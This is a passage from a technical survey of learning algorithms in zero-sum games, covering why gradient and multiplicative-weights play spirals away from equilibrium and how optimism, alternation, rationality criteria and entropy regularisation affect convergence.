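Smaller steps slow the drift away from equilibrium but never reverse it. With step size s, gradient play in matching pennies multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 1 + 16s² each round, which is above 1 for every nonzero s. The distance grows from 0.1 to 0.5 in 82 rounds with a step size of 0.05, and in about 8,050 rounds with a step size of 0.005.

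Steps that shrink over time do not help either:

| Step size in round t | Growth of the squared distance | A start at distance 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.04 per round | Reaches 0.5 in about 82 rounds |
| 1/(4√t) | T + 1 over T rounds | Reaches 0.5 in 24 rounds |
| 1/(4t) | At most 3.68 over the whole game | Ends up circling at about 0.19 |

Step sizes that shrink as 1/√t are the usual choice for keeping regret low, but Cheung and Piliouras prove that multiplicative weights can still reach the boundary with steps of that order. Steps that shrink faster can stop the players from moving outward, but the players then keep circling farther from equilibrium than they started.

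Changing the regulariser mostly just changes the shape of the loop. In continuous time, the running totals move along a level surface of a convex function, whichever regulariser the players choose. A discrete step follows a tangent to that surface, and along the tangent the function can't fall below its value at the point of contact. So Bailey and Piliouras find that the drift persists when the players use different regularisers, unequal step sizes or decreasing ones. If a regulariser allows probabilities of exactly zero, as in gradient play, the guarantee is slightly weaker, because play comes arbitrarily close to the boundary infinitely often but need not stay there.

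*Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) shows that play still drifts away from equilibrium when players see only sampled actions, and Muthukumar and colleagues show that sampling itself also causes oscillation. Rules that move play towards equilibrium change the direction of the step, for example by responding to a forecast of the next payoffs.

### Taking turns

The spiral also depends on both players moving at once. Suppose player 1 moves first and player 2 then responds to player 1's new strategy:

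new a = a + 0.2b,

new b = b − 0.2 × (new a).

The quantity a² + 0.2ab + b² is now the same before and after each round, so play stays on an ellipse. Starting from a = 0.1 and b = 0, its distance from equilibrium stays between about 0.095 and 0.105. Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, proved this in general for games without limits on the strategies, provided the steps are not too large. Physicists use the same method, called leapfrog integration, to keep simulated planets from gaining energy and leaving their orbits.

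Alternating gradient play therefore shares the good properties of continuous-time play, including recurrence. It also fails to converge, as continuous-time play does, because the conserved quantity prevents the players from approaching equilibrium as well as from moving away from it. A player who uses it has bounded regret whatever the opponent does, if regret counts each of the opponent's strategies twice, once before the player's own move and once after.

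Alternation does improve the average strategies. Nan and Kroer proved in *Logarithmic Regret for Alternating Mirror Descent* (2026) that when two players take turns with multiplicative weights, the sum of their regrets over T rounds is at most of order log T, so the gap of their average strategies is at most of order (log T)/T. The players need to know T in advance, because the step size has to be of order 1/log T. The best earlier bound on the sum was of order T^(1/3), later improved to T^(1/5). *Optimal Alternating Regret for Online Learning and Games* (2026) modifies the rules to remove the log T factor, which gives a gap of order (log d)/T for d actions.

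Fictitious play gains much less from alternation. *An Iteration Method of Solving A Game* describes Brown's original procedure, in which the players choose in turn, while most later work has them choose simultaneously. *Optimism Without Regularization* (2025) proves that the regret of the alternating version can still grow at least as fast as √T.

### Games where play settles

Some zero-sum games have a strict equilibrium, where each player's action is better than any alternative against the opponent's equilibrium action. Suppose two players each show heads or tails. If they differ, the player showing tails pays the other a penny, and otherwise no money changes hands. Heads earns a penny more than tails whatever the opponent does, so both players showing heads is a strict equilibrium. Multiplicative weights with a step size of 0.1 multiplies each player's odds of heads by e^0.1 every round.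 Starting from even odds, both players reach 99% heads in 46 rounds.

A strict equilibrium of a zero-sum game is its only equilibrium. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that continuous-time play converges to a strict equilibrium from every starting point and that, except in trivial games, their rules converge only when such an equilibrium exists. Bailey and Piliouras prove that multiplicative weights in discrete time also drives the probability of any action that no equilibrium uses to zero. When the equilibrium is strict, this leaves one action for each player.

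In most games that call for bluffing or randomising, dropping bad actions solves only part of the problem. Suppose player 1 in matching pennies has a third option, folding, that always costs two pennies. Player 1 soon stops folding, which leaves the players in ordinary matching pennies. Their strategies then circle the equilibrium if time is continuous and spiral away from it if both players update in rounds.

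## Rationality: learning the best response to an opponent that settles down

In self-play, each player faces an opponent who is learning in the same way. Other opponents play a fixed strategy, and an equilibrium strategy can be a poor response to them. In rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, the equilibrium strategy is to choose each action with probability 1/3. Against someone who always plays rock, that strategy averages 0 per round while paper scores 1, so a rational learning rule must learn to play paper.

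### Rational, no-regret and safe

Cai and colleagues (2023) define rationality in almost the same words as Bowling and Veloso: if the opponent's policy converges to a stationary (unchanging) one, the learner's policy must converge to a best response. Their definitions of convergence differ more. Bowling and Veloso require only that the learner settle on some stationary policy, while Cai and colleagues require a Nash equilibrium. This difference doesn't matter for a rational rule in self-play, because if both players' policies settle, each is a best response to the other, and the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

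A policy can have many best responses. In matching pennies, every strategy is a best response to an opponent who plays heads and tails with equal probability, so a player could keep changing strategy forever without losing anything. Zhang therefore defines rationality through payoffs, requiring that the amount a player loses by not playing a best response to the opponent's limiting policy shrink to zero.

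Rationality is different from having no regret. Suppose a no-regret player is changed to play scissors in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. Against constant rock, it scores 2 less than paper would in each of 100 rounds out of the first 10,000. That is an average loss of 0.02 per round, and the average shrinks toward zero as play continues. The player still has no regret, but its strategy never converges to paper. The best-response rule plays paper against constant rock from the second round on, so it is rational, but it has regret because it loses every round of matching pennies to an opponent who alternates. Wei and colleagues point out that no regret against every opponent, which might seem the better requirement, is computationally hard to achieve in games with states.

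An equilibrium strategy is safe because it guarantees a player at least the value of the game against any opponent. Rationality does not guarantee this while the opponent is still changing its strategy. An opponent could play rock for a thousand rounds and then switch to scissors, and a player that had learned to play paper would lose until it adjusted.

### Minimax-Q, Q-learning, WoLF and AWESOME

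In Michael Littman's minimax-Q, from 1994, the learner estimates the long-run payoff of every pair of actions in each state of the game, solves the resulting matrix game and plays its equilibrium strategy, regardless of how the opponent plays. In zero-sum games the estimates converge under suitable conditions, including enough exploration, so two such players reach equilibrium. But against an opponent that always plays rock, the learner still ends up choosing each action a third of the time. Wei and colleagues find the same weakness in several later algorithms for games with states, such as R-Max, which also need to see the opponent's actions.

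In independent Q-learning, each player ignores the opponent and estimates only the long-run payoff of its own actions. An opponent that has settled down is part of a fixed environment, so standard results for a single learner apply and the rule learns the best response, such as paper against rock. The rule fails in self-play because a player who always picks the action with the highest estimate cannot settle on a mixed strategy. In matching pennies, each player keeps learning to beat the other's current action, and the other then switches.

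Bowling and Veloso wanted to keep the rationality of a rule like this and add convergence. Their WoLF principle ("win or learn fast") changes how far a player moves but not the direction. A player learns slowly when it is winning and quickly otherwise. It is winning if its current strategy earns more against the opponent's current strategy than its equilibrium strategy would.

Matching pennies shows why this works. As before, a and b are the players' deviations from a fair coin, and player 1 earns 4ab. Its equilibrium strategy would earn 0, so player 1 is winning when a and b have the same sign. In continuous time, gradient play with learning rates r₁ and r₂ gives

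rate of change of a = 4r₁b,

rate of change of b = −4r₂a.

If both players learn at the same rate, play circles the equilibrium. If the losing player instead learns twice as fast as the winning one, play spirals inward, because the player moving away from equilibrium is always the slower one. Suppose play starts at a = 0 and b = 0.4. Player 1 is winning and moves away from equilibrium slowly, while player 2 is losing and returns quickly. While these rates hold, r₂a² + r₁b² is constant, so b reaches 0 when a is 0.4/√2 ≈ 0.28. The roles then swap, and the next quarter-turn shrinks the distance by the same factor, to 0.2. After a full loop, b is 0.1.

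*Multiagent Learning in the Presence of Agents with Limitations* (Bowling, 2003) proves convergence for matrix games with two players and two actions each. The proof assumes infinitely small steps and players who know their own equilibrium strategies. A practical version replaces the equilibrium strategy with the average of the player's own past policies, so it needs only the player's own payoffs. The evidence that this version converges is experimental. Bowling tested it on matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors, movement on a grid, a simple soccer game and a three-player version of matching pennies much like Jordan's game. In the three-player game, the outcome depended on the ratio between the two learning rates.

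Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm proved that their algorithm AWESOME has both properties in games of any size. The name stands for "Adapt When Everybody is Stationary, Otherwise Move to Equilibrium". Each player computes an equilibrium in advance and starts by playing it. At intervals, it tests whether the actions it has seen fit that equilibrium. If they do not, but the other players seem stationary, it moves towards a best response. If the other players seem to be changing, it discards its observations and returns to the equilibrium. The intervals lengthen and the tests become stricter, on a schedule that ensures only finitely many false alarms with probability 1. In self-play, the players therefore eventually stay at the equilibrium permanently.

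| Rule | What a player needs | Convergent in self-play | Rational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q | Opponent's actions | Yes, in zero-sum games | No |
| Independent Q-learning | Own actions and payoffs | No | Yes |
| WoLF, idealised | Own equilibrium strategy, exact payoff slopes | Yes, for two players with two actions each | Yes |
| WoLF, practical | Own actions and payoffs | In experiments | Yes |
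| AWESOME | The whole game, opponents' actions | Yes | Yes, if opponents eventually stop changing |

AWESOME satisfies the convergence requirement mostly by computing an equilibrium before play begins. This opens it to an objection that Shoham, Powers and Grenager raised in *If Multi-Agent Learning Is the Answer, What Is the Question?* (2007). They doubt that convergence to equilibrium is the right goal for a learner. At an equilibrium, players have no reason to go on learning, but the equilibrium gives little guidance on how to act against opponents who are not playing it. Shoham and his coauthors would rather judge a player's learning rule by its payoff against the kinds of opponents it is likely to meet, since that payoff is what the player cares about.

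In zero-sum games, two no-regret learners earn the value of the game on average even if they cycle forever, so convergence doesn't raise either player's long-run average payoff. But an equilibrium strategy is safe against any opponent, which need not be true in general games. A newcomer who studies a player's current strategy can gain little if that player has converged, but may easily exploit a player in the middle of a cycle.

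### Why an uncoupled, convergent rule should be rational

Wei and colleagues argue that an uncoupled rule that converges is also rational. Suppose player 1 uses such a rule and player 2 plays the same strategy y in every round.

1. Imagine a second game in which player 2 has only one action, and each of player 1's actions pays what it would earn on average against y.
2. Player 1's rule responds only to its own feedback. The feedback is the same in both games, so player 1 behaves the same way in both.
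3. In the second game, player 2 has no choice about what to do. It does exactly what it would do if it used player 1's rule, so the game counts as self-play.
4. Since the rule is convergent, player 1 approaches an equilibrium of the second game. Against an opponent with one action, that means a best response to y.

If y is constant rock, the second game has a single column, with payoffs of 0 for rock, 1 for paper and −1 for scissors, so its only equilibrium strategy is paper.

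The second step of the argument does not hold for minimax-Q. A minimax-Q learner tracks the opponent's actions, so it has three columns of estimates in one game and a single column in the other, and it plays differently in the two. The step also fails for the rule x* − x, which is uncoupled in the 2003 sense, because its player knows the payoff table and can tell the games apart. The argument therefore needs one of the stricter definitions of independence.

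Even then, the feedback in the two games has to match. If player 2 in matching pennies shows heads 70% of the time, heads gives player 1 an average payoff of 0.4. Under gradient feedback, player 1 sees 0.4 in both games. Under bandit feedback, player 1 sees 1 or −1 in the real game, so the second game must have random payoffs too. The convergence theorem must therefore allow for random payoffs, as the one in Cai and colleagues (2023) does.

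Some rules also use the opponent's number of actions. In Wei and colleagues' rule for players who see only their own payoffs, each player holds its policy fixed for batches of rounds, and the batch length grows with the sum of the cubes of the two action counts. That sum is 2,000 when both players have ten actions, and 1,001 when player 1 has ten and player 2 has one. The batches in the second game are about half as long, so player 1 behaves differently in the two games.

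Giving player 2 ten identical actions in the second game, instead of one, fixes this problem. The batch length is then the same in both games, and player 2's choices still don't affect player 1's payoff. Player 2 can run the learning rule and move among the ten copies, while player 1 still has to approach a best response. This change also helps with theorems that assume both players have the same number of actions.

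### Opponents who only approach a limit

The argument covers only opponents who never change, although the definition of rationality also includes opponents whose strategies converge. If player 2 is still moving, even slightly, no single one-action game gives player 1 the same feedback. Wei and colleagues say that their algorithm can handle a converging opponent, but for simplicity they prove only the stationary case. Cai and colleagues (2023) cite the argument to cover the broader definition, so they concentrate on showing that their rules are uncoupled and convergent.

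The broader claim is false in general, and a contrived rule gives a counterexample. Under A2L, each player plays the running average of its algorithm's hidden strategies, so its strategy can change only a little in late rounds. In matching pennies, the opponent's payoff from any action therefore changes by at most 2/t between rounds t − 1 and t. The contrived rule follows A2L unless a payoff ever changes by more than this, and then it shows heads forever.

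The instruction never takes effect in self-play, so the rule still converges. It never takes effect against a fixed opponent either, so the argument from Wei and colleagues holds. But suppose player 2 shows heads for 100 rounds and tails from then on. In round 101, player 1's payoff for heads drops from 1 to −1, far more than 2/101, so the instruction takes effect and player 1 shows heads forever. Player 1 then loses every round even though player 2 has settled down, so the rule is not rational, although it is uncoupled and convergent.

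Such a rule is artificial, but its existence means that rationality against converging opponents needs a separate proof. Zhang gives one for an algorithm that learns from bandit feedback in games with states. If the opponent's policy converges with probability 1, the player's loss compared with a best response to the limit goes to zero with probability 1, however the opponent chose its policies along the way. The proof tracks the reciprocals of the player's action probabilities, because the algorithm's update is simple when written in terms of them. It shows that the player eventually favours the actions that do best against the limiting policy.

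### A2L against opponents who do not use it

Without the extra instruction, A2L can handle an opponent who switches from heads to tails, though it miscalculates the payoff at the switch. It treats the opponent's moves as running averages, like its own, so in round 101 it computes the hidden payoff of heads as 101 × (−1) − 100 × 1 = −201, when the true payoff was −1. The recovered payoffs for heads now add up to −101, just as if player 2 had shown tails from the start.

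The mistake happens to help here. Player 1's hidden algorithm switches to tails almost at once, because the first 100 rounds in effect no longer count. The strategy player 1 actually uses changes much more slowly, because it is still the average of all the algorithm's past outputs. It shows heads with probability about one half in round 200 and one tenth in round 1,000.

The same reasoning works for any opponent whose strategy converges, if players have gradient feedback and the hidden algorithm is optimistic multiplicative weights. The recovered payoffs add up to t times the latest observed payoffs, so an action that does worse than a best response by a fixed margin against the opponent's limit strategy falls behind by an amount that grows in proportion to t. The probability that the hidden algorithm gives this action goes to zero, and its share of the average strategy also goes to zero,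 but more slowly. This version of A2L is therefore rational in the broad sense.

However, it does not have low regret against every opponent. Suppose player 2 repeats the pattern heads, heads, tails. After a few rounds, player 1's hidden algorithm copies player 2's previous action, because each jump in payoffs outweighs everything that came before. Player 1 ends up showing heads two thirds of the time, which earns 1/9 per round, while showing heads every time would earn 1/3. The regret therefore grows by 2/9 per round for as long as the pattern continues.

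As a safeguard, Cai and colleagues (2025) have each player switch to a standard no-regret algorithm if the player's regret exceeds the bound that holds in self-play. When each player has two actions and payoffs are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, this bound is about 17 after 150 rounds. Against the repeating pattern, player 1's regret on that scale grows by 1/9 per round, so player 1 would switch after roughly 150 rounds.

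The safeguard can also act unnecessarily. Against the opponent who changed from heads to tails in round 101, player 1's regret would pass the limit a little after round 300, although A2L was already moving toward the best response. Switching to multiplicative weights does little harm there, since it would also converge to tails, but it gives up the guarantee of convergence to equilibrium. If both players switched, their strategies would start to spiral away from equilibrium.

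### When low regret prevents convergence

The safeguard turns to a rule with √T regret because that is the best possible rate against an arbitrary opponent. Muthukumar and colleagues found that, when players see only each other's actions, this rate conflicts with convergence. They study games with two actions per player and a completely mixed equilibrium, and make the following assumptions about each player's rule:

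- Its regret after T rounds is at most of order √T, whatever the opponent does.
- It is mean-based: the next strategy depends only on the round number and the share of rounds in which the opponent has taken each action.
- It is monotonic: in any given round, a larger share of heads always moves the player's probability in the same direction, or leaves it unchanged. The direction may differ from round to round.

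Standard multiplicative weights fits this description, as do many other common no-regret rules. If both players use such rules, their strategies cannot converge to the equilibrium with probability 1.

The main idea appears in a simpler case, where player 2 is at equilibrium from the start and tosses a fair coin in every round of matching pennies. With gradient feedback, a player 1 using multiplicative weights would see that both actions have the same expected payoff, and would keep playing a fair coin if it started with one. But when it sees only actions, it has to respond to an uneven run of heads and tails.

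To see how strongly player 1's rule must respond, suppose a different opponent tosses a fair coin for 9,800 rounds and then shows heads 200 times in a row. Suppose also that the rule keeps player 1's regret below √T, which is 100 after 10,000 rounds. Player 1 earns nothing on average in the fair rounds, whatever it does. Showing heads throughout would earn 200 on average, all from the final run, so player 1 has to earn at least 100 there, or 0.5 per round. To do that, the rule must move far enough from a fair coin during the run to show heads at least 75% of the time on average.

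A mean-based rule depends only on the total share of heads, so it responds the same way whether the extra heads came from a deliberate run or from luck. With a fair coin, the difference between the numbers of heads and tails after 10,000 tosses has a standard deviation of 100, so heads outnumber tails by at least 200 about 2% of the time. Monotonicity ensures that player 1 reacts at least as strongly to a larger excess. The full proof also has to allow for luck in the fair rounds before the run, which raises the necessary excess by a constant times √T.

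More rounds do not help, because the run that player 1 must respond to and the excess that luck produces both grow like √T. At arbitrarily late rounds, the probability that player 1 is at least a fixed distance from equilibrium remains bounded away from zero. For example, suppose player 1 uses multiplicative weights with step size 1/√t in round t, and a match pays 1 and a mismatch pays 0. The log of player 1's odds of heads is then roughly the excess of heads divided by √t, which has a standard deviation of 1 at every late round. So in about a third of runs, player 1's probability of heads is below 27% or above 73%, whether after ten thousand rounds or a hundred million.

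Player 1 is still rational, since every strategy is a best response to a fair coin. The conflict is between optimal regret and convergence. Player 1 loses nothing against this opponent by failing to converge, but another opponent could easily exploit its strategy.

When both players learn, player 2's actions are no longer independent coin tosses, because they depend on player 1's earlier actions. Muthukumar and colleagues argue by contradiction. Suppose both players' strategies converged. Player 2 would then keep randomising at close to its equilibrium probabilities. By a version of the central limit theorem for dependent events, its share of heads would still fluctuate by about 1/√t around the average of its strategies. That average is within a constant times 1/√t of equilibrium because both players have low regret. Player 1 therefore sees much the same fluctuations as before, so its strategy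 cannot converge.

### Optimism, slower learning and ways around the theorem

The theorem also applies to optimistic rules, which give extra weight to the latest observations. Counting player 2's last action twice changes an excess of 200 heads by only one. More generally, the theorem holds for any monotonic rule with optimal regret that gives a bounded amount of extra weight to a fixed number of recent actions. It also holds for many rules that adapt their step sizes to the observations, because these react at least as strongly as a mean-based rule would. Muthukumar and colleagues conjecture that the result also holds without monotonicity, and prove it for the case where player 2 is already at equilibrium.

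In simulations of matching pennies, optimistic multiplicative weights converged quickly when players saw each other's exact probabilities. When players saw only actions, it was rarely close to equilibrium, even over a hundred million rounds. The same was true of ordinary multiplicative weights and a rule with a logarithmic regulariser.

Accepting more regret weakens the argument. If regret may grow like T^0.7, it can reach about 630 after 10,000 rounds. A player can then ignore an excess of several hundred heads, and a fair coin almost never produces an excess of more than 600. Against a fair coin, multiplicative weights with a step size of t^(−0.7) slowly approaches equilibrium. With two learners, Muthukumar and colleagues found that play still oscillated with this step size, though much less widely. They also say their method can yield limits on how fast play converges, with lower regret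 forcing slower convergence.

The theorem does not cover later convergent rules, for more than one reason. The matrix-game algorithm of Cai and colleagues (2023) uses the player's own sampled actions and their payoffs, so it is not a function of the opponent's action frequencies. Its guaranteed regret is also far from optimal. Against an adversary, the bound on average regret falls only like t^(−1/8), so the bound on total regret grows like T^(7/8). Ignoring constants, that is about 3,200 after 10,000 rounds, compared with 100 for an optimal rule.

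AWESOME avoids the theorem by testing for patterns over long intervals and ignoring fluctuations too small to count as evidence, but it does not guarantee low regret against an opponent who keeps changing. The bandit version of A2L also holds its strategies fixed for long blocks, so random variation largely averages out before the players respond. It too lacks a regret guarantee unless the player adds a safeguard.

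## Making current strategies converge when every action's payoff is seen

Under gradient feedback, each player sees the exact average payoff of every action. Even so, plain gradient steps move both players away from equilibrium in matching pennies. Two changes to the rule can prevent this. Optimism makes a player respond to a forecast of the next payoffs, and regularisation adds a small bonus to its payoff for keeping its strategy evenly mixed.

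### Optimistic gradient

Plain gradient play follows the slope of a player's current payoff. Optimistic gradient uses a forecast of the slope instead: the latest slope plus its change since the round before. In matching pennies with a step size of 0.05, this gives

next a = a + 0.2 × (2b − previous b),

next b = b − 0.2 × (2a − previous a).

Over many rounds, these steps add up to a total in which every past payoff counts once, except the latest, which counts twice. From a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, with an ordinary first step because there is no earlier round to compare with, the two rules soon part:

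| Round | Plain (a, b) | Distance from equilibrium | Optimistic (a, b) | Distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.2, 0.1 | 0.224 | 0.2, 0.1 | 0.224 |
| 1 | 0.22, 0.06 | 0.228 | 0.22, 0.06 | 0.228 |
| 2 | 0.232, 0.016 | 0.233 | 0.224, 0.012 | 0.224 |
| 3 | 0.235, −0.030 | 0.237 | 0.217, −0.034 | 0.219 |

From then on, optimistic play multiplies the distance by about 0.979 each round, halving it every 33 rounds. Starting from a distance of 0.1, plain steps increase it to 0.5 in 82 rounds, while optimistic steps reduce it to about 0.018 in the same time.

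To see why the double counting helps, suppose play has reached a = 0.2 and b = 0. Player 1 favours heads, so player 2 has been moving towards tails, and b fell by about 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 in the last round. A plain step doesn't use this change and leaves a where it is. The forecast is that b will be −0.04 next, so player 1 moves back by 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.008, or 4% of a. The correction towards the centre is about 4% everywhere on the circle, because in a rotation each player's payoffs change in proportion to its own distance from equilibrium. Plain steps add about 2% to the distance each round, so overall the distance shrinks by about 2% per round.

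Leonid Popov proposed this rule in 1980 and proved that it converges, as Orabona (2026) points out in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update*. Few people knew of the proof, and later authors published weaker results. Popov adds the squared distance to an equilibrium to a multiple of the squared error in the last forecast. With small enough steps, this sum never rises, and it falls whenever the strategies move, so the movement must shrink to zero. The strategies can stop only at an equilibrium, and they converge to a single one even if the game has many. In matching pennies, the proof covers step sizes below 1/12 (about 0.083), but the rule converges for step sizes up to about 0.144. With larger steps, play spirals outwards again.

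### Optimistic multiplicative weights

Multiplicative weights can use the same forecast. Each action's probability is then proportional to e raised to the power of η times its total payoff so far, with the latest payoff counted twice. Optimistic gradient slows down only near an equilibrium, but multiplicative weights also slows down wherever some probability is close to zero, which makes convergence harder to prove. Orabona proved, with help from ChatGPT on the key step, that the strategies converge to an equilibrium if the step size is small and fixed, even when the game has several equilibria.

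Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, measured the slowdown for games whose only equilibrium is completely mixed. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from equilibrium falls every round, by an amount roughly proportional to η² times the variance of the payoffs across each player's actions, weighted by how often the player uses them. For the same payoffs, a player who shows heads 99% of the time contributes about 25 times less to this decrease than one who shows heads and tails equally often, because tails gets so little weight.

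The divergence shrinks by at least a fixed fraction each round, which is called linear convergence. The fraction depends on the smallest equilibrium probability δ, and in the worst case it can be as small as e^(−1/δ), ignoring constants, or about 1 in 22,000 for δ = 0.1. Lazarsfeld and colleagues proved that convergence is this slow in some games, so no analysis can improve this dependence.

### A game where a long memory hurts

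Cai, Farina and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*, found a simple game that shows the problem. Player 1 picks a row, player 2 picks a column, and player 1 pays player 2 the amount in the table:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1/2 + δ | 1/2 |
| Bottom | 0 | 1 |

Let p be the probability of Top and q the probability of Left. In equilibrium, p = 1/(1 + δ) and q = 1/(2(1 + δ)), which are 99.0% and 49.5% for δ = 0.01. Left earns player 2 (1 + δ)p − 1 more than Right. When player 1 rarely plays Top, this difference is close to −1, so player 2 abandons Left quickly. But even when player 1 always plays Top, Left is better by only δ, so player 2 returns to it very slowly.

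With δ = 0.01, a step size of 0.1 and both players starting at 50%, optimistic multiplicative weights goes through three phases, at approximately these times:

| Rounds | p (Top) | q (Left) | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 130 | 50% to 99% | 50% to 8% | Falls from 0.25 to 0.004 |
| 130 to 2,600 | 99% to within about 10⁻³⁰ of 100% | 8% to 49.5% | Stays below 0.01 |
| 2,600 to 5,100 | Back down to 99% | 49.5% to 92% | Rises to more than 0.4 |

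In the first phase, player 2 moves away from Left because player 1 still plays Bottom too often. That makes Top the row with the lower loss for player 1, so player 1 moves towards it.

The second phase begins when p passes its equilibrium value. Left is now better for player 2, but by at most 0.01 a round, so q takes about 2,500 rounds to recover. Top remains better for player 1 throughout. Its probability can hardly rise any further, but its lead in total payoff keeps growing and reaches about 680.

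When q passes 49.5%, both players are almost exactly at equilibrium, but they don't stay there. Bottom now has the lower loss each round, but player 1's rule depends on total losses, where Top is still ahead. Bottom can gain on Top by at most 0.51 a round, so erasing Top's lead must take more than 1,200 rounds. It actually takes about 2,500, because Bottom's advantage is tiny at first. Until then, player 1 plays Top nearly always, Left stays slightly better for player 2, and q climbs far past equilibrium.

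After that, p drops towards 50%, player 2 abandons Left again, and within a little over 100 rounds the players are nearly back at their starting point. The whole loop takes more than 5,000 rounds and removes only about 5% of the divergence from equilibrium. Later loops are smaller, so play eventually converges.

Optimistic gradient starts similarly. With the same step size, p reaches 100% after about 30 rounds, and q falls close to zero, then takes roughly 1,000 rounds to recover. But this rule updates each strategy from its current value, and p cannot exceed 100%, so p accumulates no further lead once it gets there. As soon as q passes 49.5%, p starts to fall. The players then spiral into the equilibrium, with a gap that stays at about 0.01 or less.

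Cai and colleagues (2024) show that follow-the-regularised-leader also overshoots with a penalty on squared probabilities instead of entropy, even with optimism, so the difference does not come from the choice of penalty. Away from the boundary, this version takes the same steps as optimistic gradient, but at the boundary it keeps adding to its totals. They suggest that this also explains why, in solving large games, regret matching performs much worse than a variant that resets negative totals to zero, although both have similar regret guarantees.

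Their theorem shows that, for every sufficiently small δ, the gap is at least a fixed positive number at some round later than a constant times 1/(ηδ). So no single last-iterate rate can cover all games. Any such bound would fall below the fixed number by some round T, but with a small enough δ, the gap would still be at least that number at some round after T.

The proof's constants are far weaker than the example suggests. For entropy, they cover only δ below about 10⁻⁶, and the gap they guarantee is less than a millionth. Simulations at δ = 0.01 show the full effect. The theorem also assumes a fixed step size. The paper conjectures that shrinking steps would not help, and in its experiment with an adaptive step size, the loops were smaller but took longer.

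The second phase also shows that the gap can be small while the strategies are far from equilibrium. The gap is below 0.01 while player 2 plays Left 8% of the time instead of 49.5%. Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove that, in two-by-two games with a completely mixed equilibrium, the smallest gap in the first T rounds falls almost as fast as 1/√T when both players start with equal probabilities. The best earlier rate was T^(−1/6). But for any T, there is such a game in which the strategies stay far from equilibrium in all T rounds.

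### Entropy regularisation

Suppose each player receives, besides its ordinary payoff, a bonus of τ times the entropy of its strategy. In the version of matching pennies where player 1 has two buttons that both show heads, any split between the buttons was optimal without the bonus, but now only an equal split is optimal. The bonus gives every zero-sum game a single equilibrium.

The bonus also pulls play inwards. Near a fair coin, entropy is approximately ln 2 − 2a², so the bonus adds −4τa to the slope of player 1's payoff. With plain gradient steps of 0.05, the squared distance from equilibrium changes each round by a factor of

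(1 − 0.2τ)² + 0.04.

For τ = 0.2 this value is 0.962, so play spirals inwards even without a forecast. For τ = 0.1 it is 1.0004, so play still drifts outwards, though very slowly. With a weaker bonus, the steps must therefore be smaller for play to converge.

Regularisation doesn't move the equilibrium of ordinary matching pennies, because a fair coin already has the highest entropy. It does move the equilibrium if matching on heads pays 3 instead of 1. Without regularisation, both players then show heads a third of the time at equilibrium. With τ = 1, the regularised equilibrium has player 1 showing heads 46.6% of the time and player 2 31.1%, and the gap of these strategies in the original game is 0.31. With τ = 0.1, the probabilities are 34.6% and 32.3%, and the gap is 0.046. At the regularised equilibrium, a player with d actions can gain at most τ ln d in the original game by deviating,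 because deviating can't reduce its entropy bonus by more than that.

So τ has to shrink for the players to reach the original equilibrium, but not too quickly. Each reduction changes the equilibrium they are approaching, and with plain gradient steps they need on the order of 1/τ² rounds to get close to the new one. Cai, Luo and colleagues report that if players instead fix τ to suit a known final round T, the gap in that round can be of order (log T)/T.

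Regularising only one player removes the error for that player. In the game where the payoff for matching on heads is 3, if player 1 shows heads with probability x, it secures the smaller of 4x − 1 and 1 − 2x. This guarantee has a sharp peak at x = 1/3, with a slope of 4 below it and −2 above it. A weak bonus for player 1 is too flat to shift this peak. If player 2 also has a bonus, its response to x becomes gradual, which rounds off the peak and lets it move. *Asymmetric Perturbation in Solving Bilinear Saddle-Point Optimization* (2025) proves that gradient play with a small enough penalty on one player brings that player to an exact equilibrium strategy at a linear rate. The required size of the penalty depends on the game, which independent players do not know, and the other player's strategy generally remains slightly off equilibrium.

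### Stratego and language models

The players can remove the error without shrinking τ. They subtract a penalty from their payoffs for departing from a reference strategy, solve the resulting game, and repeat with the solution as the new reference. If the reference were an equilibrium strategy, it would stop changing. In the game above, with τ = 1 and a reference that starts at equal probabilities, the first four solutions have gaps of 0.31, 0.21, 0.17 and 0.12.

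*Efficient Last-Iterate Convergence in Solving Games* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) traces this use of successive regularised games to two papers by Julien Pérolat and colleagues. The second, from 2022, presented DeepNash, a program that plays Stratego, a board game in which players cannot see the identity of each other's pieces. DeepNash learned by self-play and reached an all-time top-three rank on Gravon, an online platform where it played human experts. Because its strategy is a neural network, it benefits from a method that converges without averaging. The ranking is good evidence of strong play, but it does not measure the duality gap, which nobody can compute exactly for a game of this size.

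Meng and colleagues solve each regularised game with a method that has no step size, because tuning one for every game in the sequence would be infeasible. In tests on nine versions of five smaller games, including two kinds of poker, the method converged much faster than earlier methods with last-iterate guarantees.

Self-play is also used to train language models. Cai, Luo and colleagues note that learning from human preferences can be framed as a zero-sum game in which two players answer the same prompt and each player's payoff is the chance that a judge prefers its answer. A game is useful here because a group's preferences can be cyclic. If three raters rank answers as ABC, BCA and CAB, two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so no answer is best. Choosing among the three at random is an equilibrium, because no other policy beats it more than half the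 time. Lazarsfeld and colleagues list this kind of training among the applications of optimistic multiplicative weights, so the slow cases above may matter in practice.

### Anchoring

A simpler reference strategy is the player's initial strategy. An anchored rule adds a pull towards it to each gradient step and weakens this pull over time. This amounts to a shrinking penalty on the distance from the initial strategy.

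In matching pennies, one rule that works replaces the 0.2 in the plain gradient step with 1/√(t + 2) and moves each strategy a fraction 2/(t + 2) of the way back to its starting point. In round t, the outward drift then increases the squared distance by a fraction of about 1/t, while the pull toward the start reduces it by about 4/t, so the spiral dies out. This leaves the strategies near the point where the pull and the rotation balance. Its distance from equilibrium is about 2/√t of the starting distance, or 2% after 10,000 rounds.

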